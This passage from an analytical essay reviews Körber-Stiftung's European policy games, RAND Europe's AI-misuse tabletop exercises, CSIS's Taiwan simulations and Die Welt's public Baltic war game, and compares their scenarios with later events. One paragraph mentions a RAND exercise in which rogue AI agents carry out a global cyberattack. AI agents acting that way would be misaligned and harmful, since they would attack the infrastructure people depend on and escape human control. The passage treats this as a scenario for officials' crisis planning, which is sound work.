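The teams also disagreed about a peace plan brokered by China. All of them agreed that negotiations could take place only on Ukraine's terms, but the Italian team was more inclined to support talks that might bring an early ceasefire and more willing to consider China as a mediator. The other three would have rejected Chinese mediation and looked for a European initiative. One participant said Sweden had to prevent "a kind of Minsk III", a reference to the two failed ceasefire agreements of 2014 and 2015.

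All four teams wanted to keep the United States involved, if necessary by offering help in the Indo-Pacific. The organisers suggested that Europe could offer sanctions on China if a new American administration wanted something in return for its support. In 2021 the teams had considered such sanctions as a response to a military escalation over Taiwan, and had worried about the cost. Imposing them in exchange for American help in Europe would presumably cost at least as much.

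The organisers' advice on technology concerned cyber and hybrid attacks. Hybrid attacks combine methods such as sabotage and disinformation but stop short of open war. Körber-Stiftung wanted civilian and military authorities to work together more closely, within countries and across borders. It advised governments to prepare to tell the public where an attack came from, what it was for and what they were doing about it, and to coordinate their actions in cyberspace, "including possible retaliation measures".

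This advice leaves open how serious an attack would have to be to justify retaliation, how certain governments would need to be about who was responsible, and what they might attack in return. They could face hybrid attacks like those in the second move of the CSDS exercise, which shut down the port of Rotterdam and disrupted energy grids, communications and transport. In the exercise, Germany declared a national emergency, and several governments debated whether to invoke Article 5 or the EU's own mutual-assistance clause.

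Körber-Stiftung also advised Europe to expand arms production, because Ukraine would depend on it if American help declined. It recommended building factories, bringing together experts, coordinating production across the continent and looking for partners outside Europe. In the CSDS exercise, European industry had to supply the Americans as well as Europe's own forces. Szatkowski and colleagues found that there would be too few munitions for both unless Europe had expanded production beforehand.

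### The foundation's workshop on AI

Körber-Stiftung held a two-day online workshop on AI during the 2021 Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. Its paper *The Future of AI* gives the number of participants as more than 50, while its project page gives it as 60. They came from government, business, universities and civil society around the world. The workshop had no country teams and no crisis to resolve. Participants discussed how AI might affect healthcare, critical infrastructure, border management, elections and autonomous weapons, and how concerns such as bias, privacy and international rivalry applied in each area.

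The School of International Futures (SOIF), which specialises in long-term thinking, ran the sessions. In one method, the Futures Wheel, people start with a possible change and work out its consequences, then the consequences of those. Participants also made four "artefacts from the future", everyday objects from an imagined world. SOIF's *Artefacts from the future* describes one of them, a handwritten poster for a "Data Potluck" that invites people to contribute their data for the good of the community, as they might bring a dish to a shared meal.

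The foundation and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society used the results to produce a website called AI Governance 2040 and four sets of recommendations. They advised governments to consult widely, including with marginalised communities, and to use existing organisations where possible. They also wanted providers and users of high-risk AI systems to explain decisions in ways that suit the audience. A customs officer and a machine-learning expert, for instance, need different explanations.

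The recommendations on data start from a problem with privacy law. Most of it protects individuals, but data that one person shares can reveal things about others who never agreed to it. The organisers wanted governments to support alternatives such as data cooperatives, which give groups a say in how others use their data. They also advised governments to use their power as customers. Canada's rules, for example, require the government to publish the custom source code it acquires.

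The workshop took place a year before ChatGPT's release, and much of this advice is about software that helps officials make decisions about people. The advice also assumes that governments have time to consult, so it is of limited use to a minister who learns that criminals are using a powerful AI model to attack hospitals or power stations.

### What a crisis exercise about AI asks of officials

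RAND Europe, part of the research organisation RAND, put a problem of this kind to senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. It worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each of the three sessions, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet.

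In the first of two turns, criminals are using an advanced AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials' own government has publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second turn, a competing model appears that is just as capable but has few safety restrictions. It is an open-weight model, so people can download it and run it on their own computers. The government could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer, but it has no comparable way to control the new model.

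The officials in the RAND Europe exercises first had to decide whether they were facing a national crisis. Without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating this instead of responding. The Körber teams faced a similar problem over the Balkan coup in the 2019 round, but unlike the officials, they could start by discussing a known treaty and what it required.

They also had to consider acting against a company that their own government had promoted, which would mean admitting a failure and accepting the political and economic consequences of damaging a strategic asset. The government had no reliable way to assess the risks of the company's model independently, so it had to use the company's own assessments, which might be biased. Shamir and colleagues report that participants wanted governments to have their own technical experts, and to use public funding and contracts to obtain more information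 from developers.

None of the published Körber rounds has put a team in this position. Their crises come from foreign governments, armed groups or elections, and the teams respond mainly with diplomacy, sanctions, money and troops. These would do little against an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The officials instead discussed protecting critical infrastructure, including by simulating attacks on it. They found that they couldn't decide what to protect first, because no one had assessed how exposed those systems were to AI-enabled attacks.

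RAND has also run exercises in which AI systems are the attackers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Participants play the US president's most senior national security advisers and have to work out what the attack means for the country before recommending a response.

The officials in Europe also disagreed about whether to share information on the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. They wanted international arrangements that could start working quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow. RAND Europe appears to have held a separate session in each country, so the officials could discuss what their allies might do but could not ask them. Körber-Stiftung's country teams would be well suited to this, because a German team could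 find out, for instance, whether a French team would agree to restrict an AI model that the French government had paid for.

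## How much can a round show, and how do its scenarios compare with events?

When an outcome report describes what "the German team" wanted, it is reporting the advice a handful of people gave on one occasion. The foundation plays each scenario once, and a different group of Germans might have advised something else. Fix and Giegerich called the 2019 round a "one-time simulation exercise", though they also thought it gave valuable insights into what European governments want.

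Some countries have taken part often enough to allow a rough check of whether their teams' preferences hold across crises. The Polish teams of 2019, 2022 and 2024 faced three different crises, and all of them would have done a great deal to keep the United States in Europe. That makes the Polish preference more believable than the Spanish compromise of 2020, which rests on one team's discussion. The check is weaker because the foundation does not say whether the same people came back.

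Keeping participants' names secret lets them speak more freely. In 2022 one said France could not replace the United States in deterring Russia, which a serving French official could hardly say in public. But readers can't tell whether the speaker was a defence official or an academic, and the remark would mean more from an official. The foundation could publish how many officials, politicians and academics sat in each team without exposing anyone.

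### The missing opponents

Gandziarowska-Ziołecka and Stasiak (2017), in *Simulation and Gaming for Policy Advice*, define serious games as exercises with a built-in feedback mechanism that lets participants experience the effects of their actions. A Körber round provides little such feedback, because the organisers write every move beforehand and the teams deliberate separately. It does include a discussion among all participants, which Gandziarowska-Ziołecka and Stasiak consider crucial to a game's value for policy advice.

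The lack of Russian and Chinese teams, and of an American one after 2019, matters most when a team recommends something dangerous. In 2022 the French team wanted to rotate nuclear-capable jets through Finland and Sweden despite Russia's nuclear threat, and no one played Russia's response. The round can show that this team would take the risk, but it gives little evidence of how large the risk is. The CSDS exercise on Taiwan had players for both China and Russia.

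The American team in 2019 shows what a round can miss when a government has no team. The Europeans hoped for a partnership based on shared values, but the Americans wanted to bargain and asked Europe to take on more of the burden in the Middle East and Africa. In 2022 the organisers wrote Washington's demands into the scenario, so the Europeans had no American team to bargain with.

The foundation says it wants to understand each country's interests and priorities. A team can rank those without an opponent, as the Polish team did in 2022 when it said it would accept an American guarantee even if this undermined NATO. Such rankings are probably the most useful results a round can produce. The teams' view that Europe could manage the Svalbard crisis is much weaker evidence, because whether it is correct depends on how Russia would have fought.

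### The teams' views and the organisers' advice

The reports for 2019 and 2022 put the teams' positions and the policy recommendations under separate headings, so the two can be compared. Körber-Stiftung, the organiser, sometimes adopted a team's idea, as in 2022, when it recommended the French team's proposal for a European Security Council that would include Britain. In other cases it went against a team, as when it advised Europeans to prevent separate security deals with Washington, although the Polish team would have signed one immediately.

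The origin of many other recommendations is unclear. Fix and Giegerich wrote that the 2019 recommendations "emerged during the policy game", but added the usual disclaimer that the analysis was the organisers' own. Origins are even harder to determine in the 2025 Bosnia report. Körber-Stiftung calls Türkiye "indispensable" there, which could be the Turkish team's opinion, a view all four teams shared, or the organisers' own conclusion.

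### What a game does to its players

People tend to take more risks when they play together as one team. DGAP's 2021 paper calls this "risky-shifty" behaviour and treats it as useful because it helps officials discuss weaknesses that their institutions prefer to ignore. Its authors had designed an exercise for EU diplomats about working with governments that have criminal ties. They expected to have to coax the diplomats into discussing a taboo, but came to think that the diplomats needed no coaxing and might use the exercise as an excuse to go further than intended.

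The paper also warns that officials who often play learn to steer a game towards what they already want. The designers based both warnings on their experience and did not measure either effect.

If they are right, a Körber round could go wrong in two ways. Advisers who won't have to order anyone into battle may be more willing to send troops to Moldova or Svalbard than their governments would be. Officials may also spend the day defending their ministry's existing policy, although a surprise scenario makes that harder.

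### Twenty simulations of one crisis

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran 20 simulations of the same scenario in autumn 2021, a design that can support firmer claims. *Shadow Risk* (2022) describes the scenario. In 2027 a gas pipeline explodes near Kinmen, a group of Taiwanese islands about 10 kilometres from mainland China, and damages a Chinese fishing vessel. China blames Taiwanese separatists, extends its air defence identification zone over the islands and fires missiles into the East China Sea. The players then choose an American response.

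In ten of the simulations, players could choose long-term military measures, such as stationing more forces in the region. In the other ten, they could choose only measures for the next 30 days. The scenario stayed the same, so any difference between the two groups should come from the options, apart from chance and differences between the players.

When players had only short-term options, 50% recommended announcing that the United States would escort ships and aircraft to Kinmen. With long-term options, the most common choice, at 33%, was to announce a larger American presence in the future. In a second round of the crisis, players who had put off a response tended to jump to a much stronger one and send naval forces towards Kinmen, even though delay had looked safer. In the short-term group, 60% took the milder step of sending aircraft to existing bases in places such as Japan and Alaska.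 CSIS calls the danger of postponing a response "shadow risk".

With only ten simulations in each group, one different result changes a percentage by ten points. The 33% can't be a share of ten simulations, so CSIS presumably counted something else, such as individual recommendations. CSIS did at least have a comparison, which Körber-Stiftung lacks. No German team has considered the Svalbard crisis with American help available, so it is hard to say how much of the German team's advice was due to the American refusal.

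The two designs also suit different questions. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, distinguishes games that explore a problem from games that collect data on a specific question, and notes that people often confuse the two. The Körber game is exploratory. CSIS could test whether a different list of options changes what players do, but its simulations would be a poor way to learn what Poland wants from the United States.

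Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* that war games let researchers study rare events for which evidence is difficult to observe. An American withdrawal from NATO is one such event. Körber-Stiftung could hardly recruit twenty teams of senior Polish officials to study it, but it could give two Polish teams the same scenario in separate rooms. Comparing their advice would give some idea of how much it depends on who was invited.

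### Die Welt's public war game

In December 2025 the newspaper Die Welt and the German Wargaming Center at Helmut Schmidt University, the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, held a war game. They then released it as a five-part podcast called Ernstfall, roughly "serious emergency". According to ERR News' *German wargame simulating Baltic attack dismissed as 'insulting' and 'nonsense'* (2026), the 16 players were former senior German and NATO officials, lawmakers and security experts. One team played the German government and another the Kremlin, with Alexander Gabuev, director of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, as Putin.

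The scenario is set in October 2026. Russia uses a claimed humanitarian crisis in Kaliningrad as a pretext to seize the Lithuanian city of Marijampolė. The United States declines to invoke Article 5, and Germany hesitates. Poland mobilises but sends no troops across the border. The German brigade in Lithuania fails to intervene, partly because Russian drones have mined the roads out of its base. Within a couple of days, an initial force of about 15,000 Russian troops has destroyed NATO's credibility and given Russia control over the Baltics.

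Baltic officials objected strongly. Sven Sakkov, Estonia's ambassador in London, called many such scenarios "frankly, insulting to frontline countries". LRT's *German wargaming ignores Baltic forces, sees Russia seize Suwalki Gap* (2026) quotes the Lithuanian armed forces as saying they would start fighting without waiting for Article 5 or for decisions in other countries. The forces have more than 20,000 active personnel and more than twice as many in reserve. Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, doubted that NATO would get no early warning or that local forces would stay where they were.

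Carolina Drüten, the Die Welt journalist who helped create the game, replied that it tested how Germany would decide if NATO were politically paralysed, not whether Lithuania would fight. This is a good defence, but it means the game gives little support to the claim that Russia could dominate the Baltics within days. Gabuev told the news site Meduza that European countries would have reacted faster in reality. Germany's indecision is a more relevant result, although it too comes from a single game.

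The Baltic objection also applies to the Körber rounds. Ukraine had no team in 2013, 2023 or 2024, Taiwan had none in 2021, Norway had none in 2022, and Bosnia had none in 2025. A Norwegian team might have had its own view on whether French jets and British troops should come, and under what conditions.

Because the podcast is public, critics could check how Die Welt's game treated Lithuania. *War or Peace?* (2026), a column in Foreign Policy, points out that the country's defeat takes less than two minutes of the second episode. Outsiders cannot check a Körber round in this way. But players who expect an audience may perform for it, and serving officials would probably say less. Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, complained that a newspaper had organised the game to prove a point.

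### What the scenario writers assumed

The table compares the main assumptions of the 2019 and 2022 rounds with events. The scenarios are not forecasts, so the accuracy of their assumptions does not show whether a round failed or produced a finding.

| Subject | Scenario | Events |
|---|---|---|
| US presidency | 2019: Trump wins the 2020 election. 2022: he returns in January 2025 after a disputed election | Joe Biden won in 2020. Trump took office on 20 January 2025, after Kamala Harris had conceded |
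| NATO membership | 2019: the US leaves. 2022: it stays, but does not help retake Svalbard | NATO's Hague summit declaration of 25 June 2025, which the US joined, reaffirmed Article 5 |
| Troops on the eastern flank | 2022: all US troops who arrived after February 2014 are to leave | On 29 October 2025 the US Army announced that one brigade would go home without a replacement |
| Tariffs on the EU | 2022: Trump restores them by June 2025 and demands sanctions on China | The EU–US joint statement of 21 August 2025 set a 15% tariff on most EU goods |
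| Gas | 2022: the US cuts exports to Europe | In the same statement, the EU said it intended to buy $750 billion of US energy by 2028 |
| Arms for Ukraine | 2022: Trump wants to stop supplying them | The White House paused military aid on 3 March 2025 and resumed it on 11 March. On 14 July Trump announced that allies would pay for US weapons |
| Separate deals | 2022: Trump offers security agreements in return for help against China | The US and UK announced a trade deal on 8 May 2025, without a security guarantee |

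The 2022 scenario was much closer to events than the 2019 one. It had the right president and the right year for the tariffs, but its American withdrawal was larger and faster than the one the US Army announced. A DGAP policy brief on the Trump administration describes "elements of withdrawal" from Europe, but treats the departure of most American forces by 2035 as a scenario.

Leaving NATO has also become legally harder for US presidents since the 2019 round. In December 2023 Congress barred them from withdrawing without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. In May 2026 Gabuev, Drüten and Verbovszky still described the United States as the alliance's most consequential power in *Is NATO Misreading Putin's Risk Appetite?* But LRT had reported in February that Lithuania's prime minister, Inga Ruginienė, had spoken of a contingency plan in case NATO collapsed.

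The assumptions matter mainly because they determined which dangers the teams discussed. In the 2022 scenario, Russia threatens a NATO member's territory in the Arctic. In January 2026, the threat came from Trump, who said he would impose tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland from Denmark. He withdrew the tariff threat within days. None of the teams had advice for a case in which the United States pressured an ally over its territory.

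They also did not consider American technology as a means of pressure. SWP's 2026 research paper has a chapter on how Washington could exploit Europe's dependence on this technology, either to extract concessions or in an open confrontation.

### How the teams' judgements compare

The teams mostly gave advice, which can be right even if a government does something else. But if a team understands its country's interests, its priorities should often resemble what that country later does.

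The resemblance is strongest on nuclear weapons. In 2019 the French team was willing to consider protecting other EU members, but only if the French president kept sole control. On 5 March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron said in a televised address that he would open a debate on protecting European allies with the French deterrent, and that the decision to use it would remain the president's. The 2019 British team wanted to work with France on deterrence without an institutional link to the EU. In the Northwood Declaration of 10 July 2025, the two governments agreed, outside the EU, that they could coordinate their independent nuclear forces.

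In the 2022 round, the Polish team suggested negotiating access to American nuclear weapons if American troops left for good. President Andrzej Duda asked for American nuclear weapons to be based in Poland in a Financial Times interview in March 2025, while the troops were still there. The team's confidence that Poland could win Trump over also looked reasonable that year. On 3 September 2025, Trump told Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki, that the United States would keep its troops in Poland and could send more.

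These positions were fairly predictable. French presidents have long insisted on sole control of their nuclear weapons, and Polish governments have long wanted more American protection. The teams may have described their countries' lasting interests well but had little to say about how a new crisis would change them.

In 2019 most European teams were ready to make concessions on trade and energy to keep the Americans in Europe. In 2025 the EU accepted a 15% American tariff and promised to buy American energy, and on 28 July its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the agreement was also about security and Ukraine. In 2022 the German team had recommended a "tit-for-tat" approach to American trade measures. The EU prepared retaliatory tariffs but suspended them in August 2025. The British team of 2022 had been sceptical of an American free-trade offer because it expected the offer to have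 little substance. The deal of May 2025 left a 10% tariff on most British goods.

The French and German teams of 2022 seem to have been too pessimistic about funding for Ukraine. In December 2025 EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion over two years, and Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany must relearn the language of power-politics* describes Germany as Ukraine's most important ally. Events have not tested the teams' doubts about replacing American weapons in the same way, because Europeans were paying for many of those weapons rather than doing without them.

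The 2019 teams' doubts about Article 5 have also had a small test in practice. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 on 10 September 2025, after about twenty Russian drones entered its airspace. The British team's first step in the Balkan crisis was the same. But drones in Polish airspace are a lesser threat than a coup backed by Russian warships, and the United States was still in NATO, whereas in the game it had left.

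*With, Without, Against Washington* (Lippert and Mair, 2026) puts the Europeanisation of NATO first in its list of urgent tasks. That is closer to what the other European teams wanted in 2019 than to the French team's EU-centred alliance.

### Have the rounds influenced anyone?

The clearest signs of influence come from the organisers and their partners. Fix and Giegerich presented the 2019 results to American readers in War on the Rocks, and the Atlantic Council published the 2022 report on its website. The results therefore reached specialists outside Germany, but this is not evidence that a government used them. The 2022 report mentions the subjects of three earlier rounds but does not credit any of them with changing policy.

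Any influence the rounds had on policy would be hard to trace. Under the Chatham House Rule, an official can take an argument from a round back to the ministry but cannot say who made it. Similarities between the teams' advice and later policy don't prove influence either. France and Britain, for example, had plenty of reasons to coordinate their nuclear forces in 2025 even without an exercise in Berlin six years earlier.

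Die Welt's game drew more visible attention. Gabuev and colleagues say it started a lively debate inside NATO, and WELT's *Ernstfall* came out in English because of the international reaction. The German broadcaster DW's *What do war games reveal about Europe's security future?* (2026) discussed it in July, seven months after the game. This attention doesn't show that Germany would now decide any faster.
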